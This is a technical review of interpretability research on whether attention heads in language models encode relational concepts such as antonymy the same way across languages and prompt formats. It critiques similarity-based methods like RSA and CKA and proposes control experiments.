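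Word order can affect a model's activations more than language does. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compares a model's activations for English sentences, Chinese sentences and Chinese sentences with the word order reversed. In the middle layers, the activations for the Chinese sentences were closer to those for the English sentences than to those for the reversed ones. Lists of word pairs have almost no word order, so a head that passes the test on them might still fail on sentences.

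The language of the answer usually changes too. A French antonym prompt asks for a French word, and at the last token the model is about to produce it. A head that differs between English and French prompts may therefore respond to the language the model has read or to the one it is about to write. Four kinds of prompt would separate these possibilities:

| | Answer in English | Answer in French |
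|---|---|---|
| Question in English | *hot*, *cold* | *hot*, *froid* |
| Question in French | *chaud*, *cold* | *chaud*, *froid* |

### Designing the comparison

An RSA test across languages needs the same relations and equal numbers of prompts in every language, preferably with different word pairs in each. If the French prompts are translations of the English ones, a head that encodes temperature words will respond similarly to *hot* and *chaud* even if it ignores the relation. The concept score should use only pairs of prompts in different languages, for the same reason that scores across formats should exclude pairs in the same format.

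A same-language matrix, with a 1 for every pair of prompts in the same language, serves as a control. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues scored attention heads against question type but not against language. Their prompts could be used to test both, because the language and question-type matrices would correlate at only about 0.10. But the study has no French multiple-choice prompts, so it can't show whether a head that encodes a concept the same way in English and French open questions also does so in multiple-choice questions.

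Studies of parallel sentences, which are translations of each other, need a different baseline. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, subtract the mean similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations:

shared meaning = mean cos(sentence, its translation) − mean cos(sentence, unrelated sentence in the other language)

Without the subtraction, a large component common to all sentences could make any two languages look alike.

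### Subtracting each language's mean

Representations can be centred by language in the same way as by format. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, average a model's representations over many sentences in one language and subtract that average from the representation of each sentence in the language. They reason that very frequent features of a language, such as its function words, dominate this average, while the meanings of individual sentences mostly cancel out.

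*SHIFT* (2026), a study of multilingual search, compares this method with a stronger one. For each language, the stronger method finds several directions that account for most of the activations and removes the activations' components along them.

Removing the top directions from a language's representations could easily delete the concepts in an RSA test. Suppose an attention head adds one language direction to each of seven concept directions. Its average outputs for the seven concepts in French then span only seven dimensions, so removing the top seven directions would leave nothing. Subtracting only the mean keeps the differences between concepts, so it is safer for a test with few concepts.

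### Similarity between languages

A sentence's language can be identified from a model's activations throughout its layers. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, gave Llama 3.2 1B 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each language, then checked which average each sentence's activations were closest to. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Martins and Dunn conclude that information about language dominates information about content in every layer.

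The test shows that a language signal is present at every layer, but not that it is larger than the signal for meaning. Because the sentences are the same in all three languages, their content contributes about equally to each average, and the averages differ mainly in language. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, even a small language signal could put nearly every sentence closest to the average for its own language.

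Tezuka and Inoue found that translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. These results fit a model that adds a language signal to a partly shared encoding of meaning. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports that when a model answers multiple-choice questions more similarly in two languages, its activations in those languages also tend to be more similar, relative to unrelated sentences. This correlation could arise because the model has learned some languages better than others.

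Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, applied RSA to far more languages. They ran single words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages through two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, which encode text rather than continue it. They subtracted each language's mean, built a dissimilarity matrix for each language and compared the matrices using rank correlation.

The average correlation between two languages was only 0.09 in mBERT and 0.07 in XLM-R. This agreement is slight but unlikely to be due to chance, since each of four groups of concepts, scored separately, showed more agreement than in any of 2,000 shuffles of the concept labels. In mBERT, agreement was higher for words about culture, qualities, time and number (0.13) than for words about nature and motion (0.08). Agreement was also higher between more closely related languages.

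Such low correlations don't show that a model lacks shared concepts. The comparison ranks 19,110 pairs of concepts by similarity, including many unrelated pairs whose order hardly matters. Isolated words are also ambiguous, and the models may encode words from rarer languages poorly. Comparing two lists of synonyms in the same language would show how high the correlation could reasonably be.

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) builds a dissimilarity matrix for 58 languages from mBERT's activations and finds that it reflects language families.

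Another common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Linear CKA subtracts the mean from each of two sets of activations, computes a table of dot products within each set, and takes the cosine between the two tables. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) averages CKA over all pairs of languages to find the layer where the languages' activations are most alike.

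Like the correlation between two similarity matrices, CKA ignores rotation. This makes it suitable for *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which compares models trained separately on one language each. Those models have different vocabularies and weights, so asking whether they use the same directions would make no sense. Because CKA ignores rotation, a high CKA between English and French inside one model doesn't show that the two languages share directions.

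### Changing the concept and the language separately

Patching gives causal evidence that models can handle concept and language separately. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied word translation in Llama 2 7B. They used one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

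| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian (*limone*) |
| Later layers | "book" in Italian (*libro*) |

In the middle range, the patch changed the language but not the concept. Dumas and colleagues infer that the output language reaches the last token before the concept does. The order may depend on the task, since a study of factual recall that they cite found the opposite order.

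They then changed the concept without changing the language by patching the activations at the word to be translated. When they replaced these activations from an early layer onwards, the model answered "book" in Chinese.

A model could produce the correct translation of "book" even if it encoded the concept separately for each language and had a way to translate each encoding. To rule that out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and patched in the average. They expected a mixture of separate encodings to disrupt the model's output, but the correct Chinese word became more likely. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. They found the same improvement from averaging across languages in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5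 7B.

The result favours a shared encoding, but averaging might also preserve separate encodings. If each language had its own direction for "book", the average would contain each direction at a fifth of its strength, and later layers that respond to all five could sum them to a signal of normal strength. The improvement could occur with shared or separate encodings, because averaging weakens unrelated meanings that a word has in only one language. Subtracting each language's mean and comparing the remaining vectors for "book" would test more directly whether they point in the same direction.

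The concepts tested here are also the meanings of simple, picturable words rather than relations between words. Dumas and colleagues note that more complex or language-specific concepts might behave differently.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a November 2026 study of vision-language models, separates concept from language in individual attention heads. The study gave Qwen3-VL-8B images of coloured shapes and questions in English, German, French or Chinese, such as what shape the green marker was. It then copied in head outputs from a run with a different image and a question in a different language.

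| Heads patched | Concept changed | Language changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 "gaze heads", which read the image | 82.0% | never |
| 16 "language heads" | never | 95.3% |

The same numbers of random heads had no such effect in either case. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the gaze heads, the top words were always English or Chinese, whatever the language of the question. They conclude that gaze heads supply a concept, language heads supply the language, and late MLPs combine them into a word. In a further test with photographs, setting the language heads to their average outputs for English switched 96.5% of the non-English answers to English.

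The experiment gives unusually clean evidence that a model can retrieve a concept and choose the output language with different heads, because each group of heads changes one attribute without changing the other. But the concept comes from a picture, which isn't in any language, so the experiment doesn't test whether *chaud* and *hot* lead to the same encoding.

### Shared grammatical features

Tests of grammar are closer to relations such as singular to plural. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared encodings of number, gender, tense and other categories across 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, the latter trained to be multilingual. They found candidate features in a middle layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a small number of active directions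 called features.

For each language and category, the researchers trained a probe and selected the 32 features with the largest effect on it. Two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, an overlap of 50% when measured as shared features divided by all features on either list. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' accuracy in Llama 3 to 61% on average, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop.

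The training data may favour this result. The autoencoder was trained mostly on English text, so a feature specific to Turkish, for example, was less likely to get its own direction. The researchers did check that the autoencoder could reconstruct activations in other languages.

They also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. Changing a single feature during translation often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other categories. This intervention sometimes failed or produced nonsense, and some features with a large effect on the probe had little effect on the translation. So the evidence that languages share these features is stronger than the evidence that the model relies on them when it writes.

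In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that matter for subject–verb agreement in 29 languages. A typical prompt gives a verb and a pronoun, such as *he*, and the model has to supply the verb's ending. For each language, the researchers patched each head and recorded how much this restored the correct ending. They then correlated the heads' effects between languages within each of six models.

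Among languages that change the verb with the subject, the average correlation was 0.588 (standard deviation 0.320). On a broader measure that also covers languages without this change, such as Chinese and Swedish, those languages were less similar to the first group. In all six models, English became more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where *speak* becomes *speaks*. This is good evidence that the overlap depends on the grammatical operation and not just on the language.

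Gidi and colleagues also report that shared heads distribute attention almost identically across languages, with a similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure compares only three numbers: the shares of attention on the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. Even the average shares for languages with and without agreement, which the researchers describe as starkly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

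The maps also show only which heads matter. French and Russian could have similar maps even if the same head wrote a different direction for endings in each language.

### Do function vectors depend on language?

The results of two studies of function vectors seem to conflict. In one of them, *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built vectors from prompts that translate English words into Spanish, German or French. They added each vector to prompts without examples in three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. For 120 new English words, the vectors improved the average rank of the correct translation in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Gemma 2 2B, for the word *password*, one vector raised the probability of Italian *parola* by 11 points and Spanish *contraseña* by 3.

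The three translation directions also shared most of their ten highest-ranked heads, with 8 in common in Gemma 2 2B, 7 in Llama 3.2 3B and 6 in Tiny Aya. Three random lists of ten would almost never share even one head. Laiyk and colleagues conclude that the vectors carry a largely language-independent translation signal.

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors carry information about language. In their two larger models, function vectors from French prompts pushed the model towards French answers, such as French antonyms, and vectors from Spanish prompts did so almost as much. Concept vectors had almost no such effect.

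Both results can hold, and they may reflect the same signal. All the translation vectors came from prompts with English questions and foreign answers. A signal for "answer in a language other than English" would make translations in many languages more likely. The French and Spanish antonym prompts also require foreign answers, so their vectors could contain this signal. The prompts used for steering included English-to-French translations, which would explain why even the Spanish vectors favoured French words. If so, function vectors depend on whether the examples use English or a foreign language, but only a little on which foreign language.

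The studies also measure different things. Suppose a vector makes all foreign words ten times as likely relative to English ones, and French words three times as likely again. Opiełka and colleagues would find a bias towards French, and Laiyk and colleagues would find transfer between languages because the correct Spanish word would rise past many English words in the ranking. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word that rises from rank 10,000 to 5,000 improves a lot by their measure but remains a very unlikely answer.

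A model can use the same attention heads in different languages without encoding a concept the same way, because the heads' outputs can still differ. But the outputs must have something in common, because when Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from French open-ended prompts into English ones, one head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.41 on average. The French bias they found may be exaggerated, because they added vectors at 10 to 15 times their normal strength to prompts that already contained French words.

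All three translation directions that Laiyk and colleagues used start from English, so their results can't separate the act of translating from the output language. Translation from French into English would be a useful test. If a vector from such prompts still promoted foreign words, it would encode something like "translate". If it promoted English words instead, the output language would be a large part of what it encodes.

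Xue, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (August 2026) that language made little difference to how well function vectors worked. They had Qwen3-8B label the emotions in sentences in five languages, without examples in the prompt. The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many of the emotions the model finds with how often its labels are right. The last column averages the results for the other four languages.

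| Language of the sentences | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 71.6 |

A vector from another language raised the score almost as much as one from the same language. When the prompt also contained misleading labels such as colours, the model scored close to zero in most languages without a vector, and between 35.6 and 64.6 with one. Part of the effect may therefore be a simple signal to answer with the name of an emotion. Testing a vector for a different labelling task would show how much of the effect is specific to emotions.

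The benefit was smaller when the prompt already had five examples. The score was higher with the vector than without it in 21 of 25 language combinations and lower in 4, with an average gain of 2.6 points, so the gains were less consistent than Xue and colleagues describe.

The vectors from different languages had cosines of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. These cosines are more direct evidence of a shared encoding than overlap between lists of heads, because they compare the heads' outputs. But even at a cosine of 0.95, about 10% of one vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector, and that part could encode the language. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from English and French open-ended prompts are also very similar, yet they push the model towards different languages.

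### Languages, cognates and translated word lists

The word-relation searches cover mainly English, French and Spanish. Even in the agreement study, 21 of the 24 languages that change the verb are European. Results may be weaker in other languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that activations during reasoning in Japanese and Telugu resemble those in English less than activations in languages with more training data do. Telugu differs from English in script, grammar and amount of training text, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

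Cognates, words with a common origin, can make a concept seem more widely shared across languages than it is. Martins and Dunn cite an estimate that up to 85% of Spanish and Portuguese vocabulary is cognate. They also give whole sentences that are correct in both languages, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). Identical tokens almost inevitably produce similar activations. The problem is milder for English and Spanish but still present. For example, the first pair in the Spanish antonym prompt is *final* and *inicial*, and *final* is also an English word. Researchers could leave out pairs with shared tokens, or use languages with a different script, such as Russian or Hindi.

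Machine translation introduces errors. The Spanish antonym prompt, whose words came from DeepL, pairs the masculine *inmaduro* (immature) with the feminine *madura* (mature), and gives *probable* where it should give *probablemente* (probably). A few such errors probably matter little for antonyms but could matter more for plurals and past tenses, where a wrong ending changes the relation.

Filtering can also narrow the test. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly and whose two forms differed in just the last token. This excludes the Spanish *conozco* and *conoces* ("I know" and "you know"), which split into tokens differently. The filter makes patching cleaner, but it may favour regular verbs, for which a shared mechanism is most plausible.

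A stricter test of concept heads would select them using English and French prompts and score them on Hindi or Telugu prompts, with word pairs written by native speakers.

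## When a similarity matrix misreports what is encoded

An attention head may have a high concept score because it responds to something that accompanies the concept, such as the kind of word in the answers. It may also have a low score even though it encodes the concept in a form that later layers can use. Some of these errors come from how networks represent features, and others from how researchers write prompts.

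### Simple features take up most of the variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on tasks they controlled completely. In the basic experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and was trained to compute two unrelated properties of them. The easy property was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly, even for combinations of inputs that were not in the training data.

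The network's last hidden layer still represented the two answers very unequally. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one about 5%. Both answers mattered equally for the output, and the network read them from this layer in the same way.

A feature's effect on a similarity matrix depends on how much of the activation variance it accounts for. Suppose the activations average zero and all have the same length, and each feature is a yes-or-no property that is "yes" for half the inputs. A feature that accounts for half the variance then adds 0.5 to the cosine similarity between two inputs' activations if the inputs share its value and subtracts 0.5 if they don't, a difference of 1. For a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance, the difference is only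 0.1, which other variation can easily hide.

Lampinen and colleagues then trained networks on different pairs of features, five networks per pair, and compared them using RSA. Two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance gave similar results.

According to the 2025 paper, this can also distort a noise ceiling based on how well individuals match one another. Networks trained on several hard tasks matched networks trained on easy tasks better than they matched each other, so a model could reach the ceiling without being able to do the hard tasks.

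The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

In one study, researchers trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences, such as which noun was the subject and whether it was plural. Near the output, the identity of the noun explained much more of the variance than whether it was singular or plural. The researchers suggest that features with more possible values explain more of the variance there. In a language model, the outputs of late heads may likewise vary mostly with the word the model is about to produce, and only a little with the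 relation between words.

These networks were far smaller than a language model, and the bias was not universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. But the experiments show that a feature's share of the variance is a poor measure of how well a network has learned it.

This weakens one argument about "previous" and "next", for which no head in Llama 3.1 70B scored above 0.16. Opiełka and colleagues cite the 2024 experiments as a limitation of their 2025 study, but argue that the evidence still suggests the model represents "previous" and "next" poorly or not at all, because antonyms and categories scored clearly higher and the model failed letter puzzles. However, in the small networks, variance differed tenfold between two features that had both been learned perfectly. The difference in scores therefore adds little, and the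 argument depends mainly on the puzzles, which the model mostly failed even with the normal alphabet.

Changing the similarity measure doesn't solve the problem in general. Giving every direction equal weight would amplify weak features, but it would also amplify directions that have no effect on the output. The 2025 paper points out that causal tests don't fully solve the problem either, because researchers usually intervene on features that an earlier analysis found.

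Researchers searching for concept heads have an advantage here because they know each prompt's concept. A linear classifier trained on those labels can find a weak but consistent direction that doesn't show up in the similarity matrix. In the small network, shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answer about the easy feature.

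### The same function with different matrices

Two networks can also encode the same information equally well but have different similarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are spaced 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative.

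The table shows what happens when all four preferred directions turn by the same angle.

| Turn | Response to 0° | Response to 90° | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0) | 0.43 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

Turning the preferred directions changes the angles between the activation vectors, because it does not simply rotate those vectors. For a turn of φ between 0° and 90°, the cosine between the activation vectors is sin φ × cos φ. A later layer can still recover the input exactly in every case if its weights turn too.

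The choice of angle could determine whether a hypothesis appears true. Suppose the inputs are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the design matrix has ones for neighbouring directions and zeros for opposite ones. With a 45° rotation, neighbours have a cosine of 0.5 and opposites have a cosine of 0, so the similarities correlate perfectly with the design matrix. With no rotation, all six pairwise cosines are 0, so the correlation is undefined.

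The effect shrinks with more neurons. If each neuron still responds to half the circle, the cosine varies by up to 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But the effect persists if neurons respond to narrower ranges, and training can reduce the number of neurons that matter. In one simulation, 15 neurons had only four distinct preferred directions after training.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. The similarity between two rotations depended on how the network's preferred angles happened to be aligned, but the reconstruction error did not.

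The problem arises only when the inputs have a symmetry, such as a circle on which no direction is special. Antonyms and plurals have no obvious symmetry. Weekdays and months form cycles, so the problem could affect tests of "previous" and "next". The study did not examine language models, however.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth know of no remedy that works without knowledge of the inputs. A researcher who knows the cycle can use inputs from all around it and average the similarities of all pairs that are equally far apart along it. This largely cancels the effect of the alignment, but also hides any real differences between parts of the cycle.

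### When similarity follows function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network has in choosing its similarity matrix. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, so the output is

y = W₂W₁x

and the hidden activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. The hidden activations become QW₁x, and their cosines can change a great deal.

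Many of the solutions that fit the training data equally well can have almost any similarity matrix. To illustrate this, researchers chose weights that made the hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. They also drew two elephants in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, without changing how it classified any training image.

For other solutions, the training data determine a single possible similarity matrix. These solutions minimise the total size of either the two weight matrices or the hidden activations and the second weight matrix. Braun and colleagues conclude that RSA reliably reflects function only under such constraints. Robustness to noise in the weights is enough to impose them, unlike good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs.

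The proof shows only what is possible. Training often favours small weights, so real networks are probably far less arbitrary than the elephants.

The study's result applies directly to attention heads, although the study does not discuss them. With its attention proportions fixed, a head is a two-layer linear network made of its value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O. Replacing W_V with QW_V and W_O with W_OQ⁻¹ would change the head's 128 internal numbers but not the vector it adds to the residual stream.

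Similarities between those 128 numbers therefore depend partly on a choice that makes no difference to the model. Pinier and colleagues record the heads before multiplication by W_O. Multiplying their recordings by W_O and recomputing the scores would remove the ambiguity without rerunning the model.

### Word lists that reveal the concept

The word-relation prompts have a different problem, though this is an inference from the 2026 study's data appendix and not one of the study's findings.

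Opiełka and colleagues drew the word pairs for each concept from a single list. For multiple-choice questions, they took the three wrong options from the answers to other pairs in the same list. All four options are therefore plurals in a plural question, past tenses in a past-tense question, and French words in an English-to-French question.

A head could distinguish the concepts without encoding any relation, for example by detecting only whether the answers or options in the prompt are plural nouns. Its outputs would then be similar for plural prompts in open-ended and multiple-choice form. The similarity could extend to French prompts, since Brinkmann and colleagues found features for number and tense that several languages share.

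The table gives the concept scores of three such heads, calculated for the study's 1,050 prompts. Each head sorts the prompts perfectly by kind of answer, and the order of the similarities is otherwise random.

| Kinds of answer the head separates | Concept score | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Past tenses, plurals, everything else | 0.32 | 52% |
| Also answers in a different language from the question | 0.43 | 71% |
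| Also names of categories, such as *fruit* | 0.52 | 86% |

The last head can't distinguish antonyms, synonyms and effects from one another, yet it scores above 0.48, the threshold for showing that a head encodes something shared between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. It encodes the kind of answer in both formats. As with word class, leaving out same-format pairs would not help.

Category names may be particularly easy to detect. GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 category pairs, and the researchers removed duplicates only among the question words, so answers such as *fruit* and *colour* could recur many times.

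In multiple-choice questions about plurals, a model can find the answer from spelling alone. If the word is *river* and the options are *doors*, *rivers*, *apples* and *chairs*, it can choose the option spelled most like *river* without forming a plural.

There is some evidence that the concept heads do more than detect kinds of words. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity matrix of the concept vectors has a separate block for each concept, even for antonyms and synonyms, whose answers are similar kinds of words. But those two concepts still come from different word lists. Rescoring the heads using only antonym and synonym prompts would be a useful first check, and it requires no new recordings.

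The steering experiments also don't establish that the vectors encode the antonym relation. Antonym vectors made *sweet* more likely after *salty*, and vectors from English prompts favoured Spanish antonyms in Spanish prompts. But the competing task in both tests was translation. A vector that encoded "answer in the language of the question" could have produced both results, because the antonym examples in the prompt would have supplied the relation. Mixing antonym and synonym examples would rule this out. An antonym vector should then favour *sweet* after *salty*, and a synonym vector should favour a word such as *briny*.

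### Do abstract patterns solve the problem?

The abstract-pattern task almost entirely removes the vocabulary problem, because the words are unrelated to the pattern they fill. The German and symbol versions make it even harder for an attention head to score well by responding to particular words.

But the pattern still determines where the answer appeared earlier in the sequence. Pinier and colleagues point out that in five of the eight patterns, the right answer is the only element that has not been repeated. They raise this because some heads attend to that element, as people do when they look at the sequence. We cannot tell from those five patterns whether they attend to it because it is rare or because it is the answer.

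The same overlap could inflate the concept scores. In AAABAAA and ABBCABB, the answer has appeared once, in fourth place. In ABBAABB and ABCAABC, it has appeared in first, fourth and fifth place. Each of the other four patterns has its own answer position. A head that encoded only where to find the answer would therefore fail to distinguish only 2 of the 28 pairs of patterns. By the same calculation as for the word types, its concept score would be 0.53, or 93% of the ceiling.

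Such a head would encode something abstract that applies to any vocabulary, but it would represent the result of working out the pattern, not the pattern itself. Adding the pattern ABACABA, which continues with C, would help separate the two. It has the same answer position and number of different elements as ABBCABB, and differs only in how those elements are arranged.

Tests of antonymy can't replace words with symbols, because the meanings of *hot* and *cold* make them opposites. Tests of word relations need another way to control the vocabulary.

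### A control for word relations

Yang, Campbell and colleagues separated abstract roles from tokens by using the same tokens in different roles. The same idea can be applied to word relations by giving different relations the same answers:

| Prompt | Relation | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Antonym | *hot*–*cold*, *big*–*small*, *fast*–*slow* |
| 2 | Synonym | *chilly*–*cold*, *little*–*small*, *sluggish*–*slow* |
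| 3 | Antonym | *light*–*dark*, *young*–*old*, *strong*–*weak* |
| 4 | Synonym | *dim*–*dark*, *aged*–*old*, *feeble*–*weak* |

If a head encodes the relation, its outputs should be similar for prompts 1 and 3 and for prompts 2 and 4. If it responds to the answer words, its outputs should instead be similar for prompts 1 and 2 and for prompts 3 and 4. The design also works for plurals, with *stone*–*stones* and *boat*–*boats* showing the plural relation and *rocks*–*stones* and *ships*–*boats* showing synonyms with the same answers.

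In multiple-choice questions, the options should include the right answer for each of several relations. For *happy*, they could be *sad* (antonym), *glad* (synonym), *heureux* (translation) and *emotion* (category). The final question would then be identical for all four relations, and only the solved examples would show which option to choose.

A simpler control is to shuffle the answers among the solved examples. The prompt keeps all its words, but *hot* might now go with *small* and *big* with *slow*. Todd and colleagues used such prompts for activation patching. If a head's concept score were almost as high on shuffled prompts as on normal ones, the score would mainly reflect vocabulary or the kind of answer. Shuffling can't show which, so the matched prompts are still needed.

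Few words have a suitable partner for every relation, so these controls would leave researchers with fewer pairs to choose from. The prompts may also be harder for the model, and a head might score lower because the model failed to infer the task. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each kind of prompt and compare heads on prompts with similar accuracy.

### Concepts that cosine similarity misses

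Some ways of encoding a concept produce a low concept score however carefully researchers choose the words. Suppose a head's output has two numbers:

| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Plural | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The product of the two numbers is always 1 for antonym and −1 for plural, so the output identifies the concept in both formats. But the cosine between two antonym prompts is 1 in the same format and −1 in different formats, and the cosine between an antonym prompt and a plural prompt is always 0. With many prompts in each group, the concept score is about 0.

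No straight line separates the two concepts, so a single linear classifier for both formats fails too. Subtracting each format's mean doesn't help, because the direction that distinguishes the concepts is reversed in multiple choice. An MLP in a later layer could still compute the product. This head isn't invariant to format, but a score of 0 would wrongly suggest that it contains no information about the concept.

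*Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme example of a useful code that is hard to read. Each step produces another encrypted result, so none of the intermediate numbers looks meaningful even though the calculation is correct. The method is usually too slow to be practical, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such inefficiency may push real networks towards simpler codes. Still, the example shows that a computation need not leave any pattern that a similarity matrix can detect.

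Researchers can look for nonlinear codes with a small nonlinear classifier, but a flexible classifier might learn to recognise the concept from the example words. They should therefore test it on unseen words and compare its accuracy with that of the same classifier on a very early layer. If accuracy is much higher on the head's output, the model has probably done some of the processing needed to recognise the concept. Researchers can then use the classifier to choose a change to that output and check how the model's answer responds, which would show whether the model uses that code.

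A concept can also be spread over many heads. Suppose 100 heads each add a concept vector of length 0.1 and an unrelated vector of length 1 that varies from prompt to prompt. For any one head, two prompts with the same concept have an average cosine of about 0.01. If the 100 concept vectors point in the same direction, their sum has a length of 10. The unrelated vectors partly cancel, so their sum also has a length of about 10. The cosine between the two prompts' summed outputs is then about 0.5, so the concept is clear in the residual stream even though each head's average cosine is close to zero.

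Summing the outputs wouldn't help if each head used a different direction for the concept. The average cosine would stay at about 0.01. A classifier that received all the heads' outputs separately could still combine the weak signals, given enough prompts.

The classifier that Pinier and colleagues trained on 73 heads combines signals in this way, but they chose those heads from those with high concept scores. To look for a distributed code, a researcher could leave out all the high-scoring heads and train a classifier on the rest. For "previous" and "next", the researcher could train it on familiar lists such as weekdays, then test whether it can distinguish the concepts in the rows of letters. If it can, the model has a shared encoding that the search of individual heads missed. If it can't, the case against a shared linear encoding is stronger, but the model could still have a nonlinear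 one, or one at an earlier token.

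## What invariance across surface forms establishes

Suppose researchers have solved the measurement problems, and an attention head's output for "antonym" really does point the same way on English, French and multiple-choice prompts. It is tempting to conclude that the model has an abstract concept of opposites and uses it to answer. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The head responds alike to the concept in all the tested formats.
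2. The tested formats stand for the untested ones.
3. What the formats share is the concept and nothing narrower.
4. A head that carries the concept represents it for the model.

Someone who is 80% confident of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% confident that all four hold. Opiełka and colleagues don't accept the whole conclusion. In 2026 they concluded that models contain abstract concept representations, but that the heads driving the answers are mostly different ones.

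### How alike the outputs have to be

The first premise has good support, since the best heads score higher than a head that encoded each format separately could. It is less clear how similar two outputs must be to count as alike. Within the model, two outputs are alike if later layers respond to them in the same way, which cosine similarity indicates only roughly.

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) suggest that the cosine similarity of 0.8 between English and French concept vectors was high enough for both to steer the model equally well, but the 0.7 between English and multiple-choice vectors was not.

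This is unlikely to be a general threshold, because multiple-choice vectors did steer the same model in 2026. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of one vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector. That perpendicular component could matter a great deal if later layers depend on it, and is harmless otherwise.

### A head that fails on the fourth format

The three formats differ in language, layout and kind of answer, so a match across all of them probably reflects something general rather than a coincidence. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding similarly argues that if a correlation between activations and a property of the input is not a coincidence, it should also hold for inputs that were not used to find it.

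New inputs of the same kind are a weak test. An attention head might pass on three prompt formats, but when given a fourth, an ordinary sentence such as "She expected the water to be hot, but it was", produce output unrelated to its usual antonym direction. The first three formats all listed solved examples, labelled the questions and answers, and stopped where an answer should come, so the head may encode something like "antonym in a list of exercises".

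Three formats would be a small sample even if researchers had drawn them at random. A head that works in half of all formats has a 12.5% chance of passing three random ones. If all 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B were like that, about 640 of them would pass. To show at the 5% level that a head works in at least 90% of formats, a researcher would have to test it on 29 random formats without a failure, and on more than 29 if they had picked the head from thousands of candidates.

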